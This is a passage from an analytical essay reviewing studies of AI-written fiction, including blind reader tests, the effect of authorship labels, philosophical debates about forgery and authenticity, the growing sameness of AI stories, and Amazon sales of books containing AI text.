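Under the other interpretation, readers still prefer typical text, but the text is typical of one author. A model trained on Marilynne Robinson's novels produces what is usual for Robinson, whose published prose has already been edited. It does not mix her choices with other people's, as the model in the example of the ten writers does. Readers may enjoy an excerpt that captures a good author's usual manner without the lapses of a human imitator.

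The experiment gave the human imitators several disadvantages that fit this second reading. They saw 20 excerpts, while the model learned from the author's complete works, probably including the rest of the book that the test passage came from. They were also writing in someone else's voice, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon concede that the imitators may not be very good mimics. The researchers had GPT-4o correct the fine-tuned excerpts for grammar, spelling, awkward phrasing and logical inconsistencies. They describe no such step for the human excerpts, and the human version of Kant's email misspells "fantasizing". The first premise attributes the removal of errors to learning from many people, but here it was partly due to GPT-4o's corrections. All the models wrote at a temperature of 1, so a low temperature did not contribute.

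These disadvantages matter most when comparing the model with the authors it imitates. The researchers did not test the quality of the original passages because they feared that readers would recognise them. The fine-tuned model beat graduate students imitating Robinson, but whether it writes as well as Robinson is unknown.

The results for individual authors give some support to the second reading. If readers like what is typical of a good author, the AI should do best on quality where its imitation is closest. Across the 30 authors, the AI's share of the style judgements correlates with its share of the quality judgements at about 0.43, or 0.41 without Tulathimutte. But readers might also judge a better-written excerpt to be closer to a famous author's style, which would produce the same correlation.

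Some authors don't fit this pattern. Readers found the AI excerpt closer to Kazuo Ishiguro's style 94 percent of the time but better written only 49 percent of the time. For Tulathimutte, readers found the AI excerpt closer in style in only 18 percent of judgements, yet two of the three experts had praised its narrative voice. They enjoyed something distinctive but not especially typical of Tulathimutte, which favours the first reading, though a single excerpt can't settle the matter.

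### Experiments that could separate them

The two readings make different predictions about experiments that researchers could run with the same materials:

| Experiment | If readers do not want typicality | If readers want what is typical of a good author |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the fine-tuned model's temperature moderately | They like the text no more, or less | They like it more |
| Fine-tune on unremarkable novels | They like the text more once the AI mannerisms are gone | They like it little more, or not at all |
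| Compare the model with unpublished passages by the author | The author wins or ties | The model wins or ties |
| Correct the human excerpts as GPT-4o corrected the AI ones | The AI's lead hardly changes | The AI's lead shrinks |

The temperature experiment is probably the cleanest, because it changes how typical the text is of the author without changing the author, the content or the training. It would need moderate temperatures, because very low ones can make a model repeat itself. The corrections are easy to make but are the least decisive test, because readers who don't care about typicality may still dislike misspellings.

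Researchers could apply surprise scores like Sui's to the existing texts, scoring each fine-tuned and human excerpt once with a general base model and once with the model trained on the author. If the second reading is right, readers should prefer excerpts that the author-trained model predicts well, even when the general model predicts them poorly. If neither score predicts readers' choices, neither kind of typicality matters much.

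The experiment with unremarkable novels would also test the claim in the follow-up's subtitle that expert-level writing emerges from fine-tuning on "high-quality books". All 30 authors were acclaimed, so neither paper shows that the quality of the books mattered. Fine-tuning on any human fiction might have been enough to remove the assistant's manner.

A newer model comes close to part of this test. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) trained a model on public-domain novels by many authors. They summarised each book at several levels, from its premise down to individual scenes, and the model learned to turn a prompt into these plans and then into the book. They argue that assistants write generic fiction partly because their training discourages deception, moral ambiguity and unreliable narrators, all of which novels need. Their model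 wrote less like a typical assistant and outperformed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in an evaluation of writing quality.

This model learned from more than one author, so its success suggests that dropping the assistant's usual style may be enough to improve the prose, which would support the first reading. But old novels still in circulation are not a random sample of fiction, and the evaluation compared models only with one another. A fairer test would train a model on forgotten novels and ask expert and general readers to compare the results with human work.

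## Authenticity and the effect of knowing who made a work

Readers usually have some idea of who wrote a text and why, but a blind test withholds this information. People who think it matters often say that human work is authentic. In *Authenticity in aesthetics*, Windsor and García Carril Puy (2026) argue that to call a thing authentic is to assert that it really has some feature it is supposed to have. The feature depends on the context. For writing, it may be that the named author wrote the text, that the text expresses the author's own experience, or that it shows habits by which a reader could recognise the author.

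Love letters can have any of these features without the others. Suppose Tom writes to Anna, misspells "gorgeous" and compares her laugh to a boiling kettle. The table compares his letter with others he might have signed:

| Letter signed by Tom | Tom wrote it | It expresses Tom's experience | It bears the marks of his hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| His clumsy letter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A letter he writes while feeling nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
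| A polished letter from a model asked for "a love letter" | No | No | No |
| A polished letter from a model given two pages of his memories | No | Partly | No |
| A letter from a model fine-tuned on his old emails | No | No | Yes |

Anna may agree that the polished letters are better written and still prefer the clumsy one, because she wants to know what Tom feels and whether he would spend an evening trying to say it. A stranger comparing the letters in a blind test would have no such reason and might well pick a polished one. Readers of fiction are usually somewhere in between, because they have never met the novelist but may care whether a story about grief comes from someone who has grieved.

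The traces a writer leaves in the wording are the only part of a work's authenticity in the text. Experiments that keep the words fixed and change the author's name therefore test what readers believe about who wrote the text and the experience behind it.

### Queneau's bus story with true and false labels

*Exercises in Style* (1947), by the French writer Raymond Queneau, tells the same trivial story about an argument on a bus in 99 styles. For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 of these exercises in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plainest version in each of the 30 styles. They then showed 556 people five pairs of passages each and asked which passage better matched the style. Some participants saw no authors' names, some saw the true ones, and the rest saw the names swapped, so that GPT-4's passage appeared to be Queneau's.

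Participants chose GPT-4's passage 55.3 percent of the time without names, 47.8 percent with true names and 61.5 percent with swapped names. The human label raised a passage's share by about seven points, half the 13.7-point gap between the last two figures. Those two figures average 54.7 percent, close to the result without names, so GPT-4's text had an advantage of about five points over an even split, apart from the label's effect. With true names, the two effects nearly cancelled out.

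Fame may explain part of the seven points, because the human label named Queneau and his translator. The effect remained when Haverals and Martin used the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they tested these only with AI models as judges. They also asked about style, and a reader can think a passage matches a style perfectly without enjoying it.

The labels affected AI judges much more than people. Thirteen models chose GPT-4's passage 49.4 percent of the time without names, 29.8 percent with true names and 64.1 percent with swapped names. The reasons they gave also changed. Wright's version of the story in Cockney, the working-class London dialect, uses heavy phonetic spelling, while GPT-4's mostly adds slang. One model praised Wright's "deep commitment to representing the Cockney accent" when the names were true, but another called her version "nearly incomprehensible"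 when they were swapped. The models chose GPT-4's Cockney version 9 out of 39 times with true names and 35 out of 39 with swapped names. Haverals and Martin suggest that models absorb people's prejudice against machine writing during training, partly through preference data, but they did not test this.

In a larger experiment, 14 models judged the same pairs of texts once with the true names and once with the names swapped, and explained each choice. When a model discussed both times whether the texts followed a formal rule, it changed which text it favoured on that point in 30 percent of cases, although anyone can check such a rule. When it discussed clarity both times, it did so in only 9 percent. Names seem to affect a model's opinion of clarity less than its opinion of most other qualities. The same may be true of human readers, but the people in this study gave no reasons for their choices.

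One exercise was a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e". Wright's version has none and GPT-4's has nine. Twelve of 31 people chose GPT-4's version when they knew who had written it, compared with 6 of 33 when they thought a person had. The samples are small, but there is no sign that people excused the broken rule because they believed a person had broken it. The AI judges were more lenient when GPT-4's version was presented as human work, and the share that chose it rose from 29 to 64 percent.

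### A penalty that was hard to remove

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), by Raj, Berg and Seamans, tested labels on a much larger scale, in 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. Typically, each participant read one short text by ChatGPT and was told that it was written either by AI or by a person, usually "a participant in a prior study". The human label carries no prestige, which avoids the problem with Queneau's name. According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, disclosing AI use lowered ratings by an average of 6.2 percent.

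The result did not appear every time. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reported no meaningful effect for short stories, and a few of the 16 later experiments found no clear effect on some ratings. The average is therefore more reliable than any one experiment.

Their *Online Appendix* describes many attempts to change the size of the penalty. The researchers compared first-person with third-person stories, poems with prose, and stories about humans with stories about animals, aliens and robots. They asked some readers to judge artistry and others to judge objective quality, and had some first read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities. None of this reliably made a difference, although some attempts seemed to work at first. Stories about aliens had a smaller penalty in one experiment, but not in the next. Giving the AI a name, a gender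 and a picture seemed to make the penalty larger, but this effect did not appear in two further experiments testing the same idea.

Readers also marked down texts described as written by a person with AI, about as much as they did texts attributed to AI alone.

The AI label might have drawn attention to real faults in the ChatGPT samples. To check this, the researchers used five human-written stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022, and told some of the 1,572 readers, falsely, that AI had written them. This lowered the appeal score of even these prize-winning stories by 0.393, and the claim that a person had used AI lowered it by 0.390.

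Participants also rated texts with an AI label as less authentic. According to the trade-press summary *The authenticity penalty*, the label's combined effect on evaluations was −0.327, and about 89 percent of that (−0.292) was associated with lower perceived authenticity. This is weaker evidence than it appears that lower perceived authenticity caused the lower evaluations, because the same people gave both ratings within minutes, and someone put off by the label may rate the text lower on everything.

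The ratings do not show directly what readers meant by "authentic". The words were identical, so readers must have been responding to who wrote them or to the author's experience, rather than to signs of human work in the text. Experience looks more likely, because in several of the experiments the penalty also disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how well readers thought the author understood human feelings.

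### Lower ratings at the same price

Readers who rate a story lower may still want to know how it ends. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the American author Jason Brown, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. All 654 participants read about Brown and then read the story. Half were told that ChatGPT had written it, and the other half believed Brown had.

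The story stopped as the professor began to answer a student's email. Participants then stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend typing out text for it. The researchers drew an amount at random, and anyone whose limit was at least that high gave up that amount and got the ending. People do best by stating their true limit under this rule, because a higher one risks giving up more than the ending is worth to them and a lower one risks missing the ending at an amount they would have accepted.

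The AI label lowered an overall rating of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, with large drops in the ratings for authenticity and atmosphere. It hardly affected how much money or time people offered. The average offers of the two groups differed by 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes. Reading time fell by only about 2 percent. Abel told The Bowdoin Orient (2026) that the lack of any difference in willingness to pay "really surprised us".

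The contrast is less striking than it sounds, because a small difference in ratings should lead to only a small difference in payment. Across participants, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer 4.8 cents higher, so a 0.28 standard deviation drop in ratings would predict a drop of about 1.3 cents. The experiment could rule out only drops in offers larger than 0.18 standard deviations, or roughly two to three cents. The label therefore did not greatly reduce what people would pay, but readers may still have offered slightly less.

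About 37 percent of participants said they would pay more for a human story, most often because they found human writing more meaningful. This group is better evidence of a gap between words and actions. The AI label lowered the ratings they gave by half a standard deviation but had close to zero effect on what they offered.

These people had already read half of the story. Curiosity about the plot may be enough to make someone pay for the ending. Abel and Johnson note that a label might matter more when people are deciding whether to start reading. Their participants also chose in private, whereas some buyers might pay extra for human work to be seen supporting it. In one experiment, Raj and colleagues offered readers another text in exchange for a ten-cent bonus, and the AI label again had no significant effect on how many accepted.

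### Bias or a fact about the work

Haverals and Martin call the label effect a bias. A reader who rates the same words lower under one name than another seems to be judging the name. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly over forged paintings.

In the 1930s the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren forged works by Vermeer. Dutton, in *Artistic Crimes*, recounts that a leading expert called one of them "the masterpiece of Johannes Vermeer of Delft". Van Meegeren confessed after the war, when he was on trial for selling a national treasure to the Nazis. The canvas looked the same after his confession, so if it was beautiful in 1937, how could it have become less beautiful? The writer Arthur Koestler concluded that a painting's origin has nothing to do with its aesthetic qualities, and that someone who prefers an original to a copy they can't tell from it is confused or a snob.

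Dutton's reply starts with an example in which Smith admires the speed and control of a pianist on a recording of Liszt, until Jones tells him that an engineer sped up the tape. Smith loses his enthusiasm, though the sound has not changed. Dutton thinks Smith is right to be disappointed, because nobody actually played what he thought a person had played with ten fingers. For Dutton, every work of art is in part a performance in which someone solves problems with limited means, so we can't judge how well the artist did without knowing what the artist did.

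Dutton borrows another example from the philosopher John Dewey. Someone who admires what seems to be a carved object, then learns that it is a natural accident, like driftwood, can still call it jagged or graceful, but no longer witty or economical, since those words describe what a maker did. Dutton doubts that anyone, except perhaps infants, experiences only the look or sound of a thing.

On Dutton's view, a story by a model can still have value. Smith might admire the engineer's skill, and readers might likewise admire whoever built or prompted the model. But they would be admiring a different achievement, so a reader who learns that a model wrote the story has good reason to reassess it.

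Irvin (2007), in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, agrees that origins matter but thinks Dutton gives achievement too much weight. She imagines a painter with failing eyesight who works through a small magnifying glass and has to remember the details of the rest of the canvas. Critics have noticed that two parts of the painting clash in style. Once they learn about the painter's eyesight, they can explain the clash and may blame her less for it, but Irvin sees no reason to consider it less of a flaw. Similarly, a reader who learns that an exhausted nurse wrote a story between shifts may admire the nurse more, but the story's wooden dialogue is still a flaw.

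Irvin argues that an undetected forgery does harm mainly by teaching people the wrong things about other works. In an example Dutton mentions, Van Meegeren's later forgeries looked more and more like his own work, but experts accepted them because his earlier ones had already changed their idea of a Vermeer. A model's story sold under a novelist's name could mislead readers about the novelist in the same way, even if they enjoyed it.

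Irvin also builds on an argument by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who held that knowing one of two identical-looking paintings is a forgery already makes an aesthetic difference, because it gives us a reason to look harder. Haverals and Martin's participants instead decided faster when they saw authors' names, taking about 90 seconds compared with 116 seconds without them. They seem to have used the names as a shortcut, which is closer to what Koestler complained about.

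The label experiments can't settle the dispute by themselves, since both sides expect ratings to fall. It is more useful to ask what readers were rating. On most views, how predictable a plot is doesn't depend on who wrote it, so Abel and Johnson's participants seem to have made a mistake when they found the story more predictable because they thought ChatGPT had written it. Calling a text creative, however, partly credits someone with creating it, so Dutton's argument applies to ratings of creativity. Ratings of enjoyment fit neither description well. A reader who enjoys a story less after learning who wrote it has made no error about the story, just as Smith makes no error about the sound of the piano.

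By this standard the AI judges were clearly biased, since they changed their verdicts on whether a text followed a rule. The human penalty is probably a mixture of bias and reasonable reassessment, but no experiment has measured how much each contributes.

### When a mistake makes someone more likeable

Readers who know the author might also come to like the flaws. The best-known evidence is a 1966 experiment by Aronson, Willerman and Floyd, reported in *The effect of a pratfall on increasing interpersonal attractiveness*. According to MEL Magazine's *Screwing Up Can Make You More Likable If You’re Doing It Right*, 48 male students heard recordings of people trying out for a quiz show. One contestant answered 92 percent of the questions correctly and another 30 percent. In some recordings, the contestant then spilled coffee.

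The spill made students like the able contestant more and the average one less. Averaged over both contestants, it had no significant effect. The usual explanation is that a very able person seems distant, and a small accident makes them seem human. doc.surf's *pratfall effect* reports that men showed the effect more strongly than women in a 1972 study, and that other later research found it depends heavily on how serious the blunder is.

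The experiment was small, with about a dozen students for each recording, and it measured how much they liked a person. Applying the result to writing takes care, because a bad sentence is direct evidence of how well someone writes, whereas spilling coffee is unrelated to how well someone answers quiz questions. The closest equivalent in writing would be a slip that has little to do with the author's talent, such as a misprint in a great novelist's letter, while wooden dialogue from an unknown author is more like a wrong quiz answer.

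Even for harmless slips, the effect depends on readers already thinking highly of the author. In a blind test, readers can judge ability only from the passage, so a flaw can only count against it. Once readers know who wrote it, a few flaws may help an established writer, but the same flaws would, if anything, hurt a beginner.

Effort could help beginners more, since a writer needs no reputation to have worked hard. In three of their experiments, Raj and colleagues asked readers how much effort had gone into a text, and readers credited AI with less. Among readers who gave the same answer about effort, the AI penalty disappeared, and in one experiment AI texts did better. Readers may therefore dislike AI stories partly because they think the stories took little effort. But as with authenticity, the dislike may come first and lead readers to assume that little work went into the story. Dutton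 quotes a related remark by the philosopher Kendall Walton that the Grand Canyon would hardly be an achievement for an all-powerful God, because "the result is too easy to be impressive."

### What a known author gains

Readers seem to judge a flawed text somewhat more favorably when they know a person wrote it. For Queneau's exercises, the human label slightly outweighed the advantage of GPT-4's text. In Sears and Weisberg's experiment, the label was worth about 3 percent, half of the AI stories' advantage in quality. A label can make up for a small difference in quality between two stories by strangers, but probably not for a large one.

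The gain should be greater when the reader cares about the writer, as Anna does. Tom's misspelling also helps her in another way, because it is evidence that he wrote the letter himself. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that Tom or a model wrote it, that 40 percent of Tom's letters contain a spelling mistake, and that 2 percent of a model's letters do. After seeing a mistake, she can be about 95 percent sure that the letter is his:

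$$\frac{0.40}{0.40 + 0.02} \approx 0.95$$

A spelling mistake suggests a human writer only while people who use models leave the output polished. If half of them asked for a mistake to make the letter look real, and always got one, 51 percent of model-written letters would contain a mistake. The same calculation would then give Anna only a 44 percent chance that Tom wrote the letter, slightly less than before she noticed the mistake, so she would learn more by asking him about the kettle.

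## From liking one passage to buying and reading many

Suppose a reader would give each of ten stories about lighthouse keepers 7 out of 10 if she read it on its own. When she reads them in a row, each story loses a point for every one she has already read, so the fourth gets a 4. Each story in a second, more varied set of ten would get a 6 on its own and lose only 0.2 points for every earlier one. In a blind test with one story from each set, she would prefer the lighthouse story by 7 to 6. After four stories from each set, she would have enjoyed the varied ones slightly more in total, by 22.8 points to 22.

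If the similar stories start with an advantage of $a$ points, and each earlier story costs them $c$ points more than it costs the varied ones, the totals are equal after

$$n = 1 + \frac{2a}{c}$$

stories, or 3.5 in this example. An advantage of 0.3 points would last for seven stories if $c$ were 0.1. The blind tests asked people about each text or pair separately, so they were not designed to find such an effect.

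### Better singly, more alike together

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, measured how appealing individual stories were and how much the stories varied as a set. They asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults. About a third worked alone, a third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. The participants wrote the stories themselves and could not paste in the model's text. Another 600 people each rated about six stories on nine-point scales, without knowing which writers had received ideas.

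Stories by writers who could ask an AI model for five ideas scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty than unaided stories, and about 0.37 points higher for both enjoyment and quality of writing. Writers who had done poorly on a creativity test gained the most, and the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

The stories by writers with access to ideas were also more alike. On a similarity scale that runs to 100, access to one idea brought a story 0.87 points closer to the average of its group, and access to up to five brought it 0.72 points closer. The shifts are small, but the unaided stories covered a range of only 8.1 points, and the writers were free to ignore the ideas. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer gains by asking for ideas, but the stories lose variety if everyone does. The raters saw a random mixture of stories from all three groups,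 so the experiment cannot show whether readers would mind the sameness.

*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports a similar pattern. As people handed more of the creative work to AI, each story combined more genres but drew less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy and mystery.

Models released since GPT-4 have not become more varied. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same prompts from 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, measuring how far apart in meaning the answers from different companies' models were. When the prompt asked for unusual uses of an everyday object, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. For 100 open-ended requests from real users, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32.

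D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by ten models with human stories from a Reddit writing forum. The models' stories were more similar to one another than the human stories were. The leading models in particular converged on a generic plot that resembled those of many individual human stories. A reader who gets bored with one model's stories may therefore find another model's stories much the same.

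### Do readers tire of similar stories?

Enjoyment usually declines when people repeat a pleasant experience, but the decline varies between people. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* distinguishes people whose enjoyment stays flat from those whose enjoyment falls steadily or rapidly. Breaks sometimes help. Epstein and colleagues reported in 2011 that people who ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks did not tire of it. But Galak, Redden and Kruger found in 2009 that people who had heard the chorus of their favourite song 20 times had hardly regained their enjoyment of it three weeks later. Someone who reads one AI novel a month may tire of AI novels much more slowly than someone who reads one every evening.

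People also underestimate how much they will enjoy repeating an experience, such as a film or a museum exhibit, even when their enjoyment does decline. *Enjoy It Again* (O'Brien, 2019) showed this in seven studies with 3,356 participants, comparing some people's predictions with the enjoyment of others who actually repeated the experience. The main reason seems to be that people discover things they missed the first time, which happens more with complex material. This fits the earlier example of the reader who came to love a difficult poem, but it gives less reason to expect that people will enjoy rereading a plain story whose every detail is clear the first time.

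Heavy users of AI fiction seem to want repetition. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) analysed 573,453 English conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, held through a free public website in 2023 and 2024. About a third involved requests for fiction. Among users with at least two of these fiction conversations, on average 42 percent of a person's opening requests nearly repeated another of their own. For the ten most active users, the average was 85 percent. One of them began the same scene, in which a video game character goes into labour, thousands of times over several months.

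Some users may have repeated a request because they disliked the last story. Those who got bored presumably left. Only 2 percent of the fiction users produced more than 80 percent of the fiction conversations. These users also chose the characters and plots themselves, unlike someone who buys a novel. Even so, their behaviour makes it hard to believe that everyone soon tires of near-identical stories.

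### Sales of novels with AI text

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed 14,419 genre novels, nearly all self-published, that went on sale on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. Three of the four researchers had also run the excerpt tests with expert and general readers. The team ran the full text of every book through Pangram, the AI detector from those tests, and matched the results to daily sales. None of the books carried a notice about AI.

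The table covers advance orders and roughly the first three months of sales. It combines the figures that Chakrabarty and colleagues give for several cutoffs, and the last column divides each group's share of sales by its share of titles:

| Share of text flagged as AI | Share of titles | Share of sales | Sales per title (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 1.14 |
| Up to 10% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 1.00 |
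| 10 to 25% | 4.9% | 4.0% | 0.82 |
| 25 to 50% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 0.84 |
| More than 50% | 15.0% | 7.9% | 0.53 |

Books with more than 25 percent AI text made up 20 percent of titles but only 12.1 percent of sales. They were also 10 percent of the titles in the top-selling 5 percent. Their true average sales may be lower still, because the sample excluded titles that had hardly sold.

Yet these books' share of quarterly sales rose from near zero in early 2023 to about 20 percent by mid-2026. By then they also made up 31 percent of new entries to the top 25 sampled titles in each genre. One sold 80,431 copies in its first year and brought in $643,000. There were also many more of these books, so their rising share does not show that the typical one became more popular. Books without AI text still earned more per title, but their lead shrank, mainly because their own revenue fell.

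The most successful AI books shared a lot of wording with existing books. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for phrases of at least five words, such as "my stomach flip-flopping like a fish out of water", that occur in no more than five books in Google's index and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. These phrases covered 45.0 percent of the text in the 50 highest-earning books with more than 25 percent AI text, and 37.7 percent in the 50 highest-earning with none. In 200 books that had won or been up for major literary prizes, they covered 19.1 percent. Buyers of genre fiction evidently don't insist on original wording. But phrases this rare are not typical, so the finding only indirectly supports the third premise.

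### Ratings and the authors who use AI

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, studied a wider market that includes travel guides and self-help. They ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 Amazon e-books through Pangram and estimated each book's readership from its number of customer ratings. Among books released from 2023 to 2025, those with AI text in the preview had 61 percent fewer ratings than other books, after adjustments for age, category and month of release. Across the whole sample, AI books averaged 4.22 stars and human books 4.46. The AI books cost about half as much, so high prices cannot explain why fewer people read them.

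To find out how much depended on the authors, Reimers and Waldfogel took eight narrow categories, such as fantasy and world history, and collected all the recent books there by several thousand authors. They could then compare books with and without AI text by the same person. Converted to percentages, their estimates of how many fewer ratings the AI books received are:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
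| Compared with books by all authors | 89% | 84% | 78% |
| Compared with the same author's other books | 35% | 30% | 29% |

Most of the gap comes from differences in who uses AI. New authors used it far more than established ones, and among established authors, the less successful used it more. An author's books still received about a third fewer ratings than expected when that author used AI.

The overall gap narrowed by 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel attribute the decline in the same-author gap to better technology, but those estimates are imprecise. The 2023 figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 55 percent, so the fall from 35 to 29 percent may be chance. Much of the overall narrowing may instead have come from better authors starting to use AI.

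### Why low sales do not refute the blind tests

In a blind test, readers give both texts the same attention and don't see the cover, the price or the author's name. In a shop, an AI book may sell badly because a beginner wrote the prompts, nobody edited the result and nobody advertised it. Chakrabarty and colleagues identified 385 authors who kept publishing AI-heavy books after their first. 287 of them increased their monthly output, and the most prolific published dozens of books a year, which leaves little time to revise or promote each one. Comparing books by the same author does not remove this problem, because authors may use AI for the books they care about least.

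The market study could also have counted novels with the best AI prose as free of AI text, since the detector, Pangram, missed nearly all of the fine-tuned models' passages in the excerpt tests. The market study used a newer version of Pangram, though, which may catch more. Careful editing might also hide AI text from the detector. Reimers and Waldfogel's method would miss AI text that starts after the preview.

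Errors in the other direction matter less. Pangram's reported rate of false alarms is 0.04 percent. If that rate applied independently to each of 300 passages in a human-written novel, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

$$1 - 0.9996^{300} \approx 0.11$$

Some human novels may therefore be in the group with up to 10 percent AI text, but random errors would almost never push one above 25 percent.

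AI stories could also win most blind comparisons and still produce few bestsellers, even with equal editing and marketing. Suppose the appeal of human stories averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, while that of AI stories averages 5.3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both follow bell curves, a random AI story beats a random human one 57 percent of the time. But about 9 percent of the human stories score above 7, compared with 0.03 percent of the AI stories. Readers who use rankings and reviews to choose from a large shop mostly see the top of each distribution. This cannot fully explain the market figures, because AI books also had fewer ratings on average.

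### Why a short test is a poor guide to sales

The market figures are still evidence against predicting a book's popularity from readers' preference for one passage. Amazon shows shoppers the opening of a book, so smooth prose can win them over before they pay. If that advantage were decisive, AI-heavy novels should have sold at least as well per title as the others, unless their authors' obscurity or lack of marketing outweighed it. A lack of marketing also explains the lower sales more easily than the lower star ratings, since most people who rate a book have presumably read at least some of it.

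Dislike of AI authorship probably explains little of the gap, because few buyers seem to have suspected it. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined 863 critical reviews of 78 bestsellers in Amazon's non-fiction categories and found that 4.4 percent of the reviews mentioned a suspicion of AI authorship. The share was 35 percent for books about generative AI and below 6 percent in every other category. Reviewers who suspected AI complained more than other critics about shallow content, which is easier to miss in one paragraph than in a whole book. The book that drew the most suspicion still averaged 4.1 stars, so star ratings may hide some of this dissatisfaction.

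In their study of excerpts, Chakrabarty and colleagues argued that short AI passages can already be combined into long works with human guidance. An 80,000-word novel contains about 180 passages of the length they tested. A reader could like every one of them and still feel cheated if the detective solves the murder with a clue that no chapter mentioned, because that flaw is not in any single passage. A simile that works once may also irritate readers by its fifteenth use.

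Sales records don't show who finished a book. The sales data that Chakrabarty and colleagues used also don't separate purchases from borrowing through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, where trying another book costs nothing extra. Human books had a smaller sales lead in genres where more titles were available through the service. Amazon records how many pages people read, and researchers could use those records to check whether readers abandon AI-heavy novels earlier than human ones, and whether those who finish one go on to the author's next.
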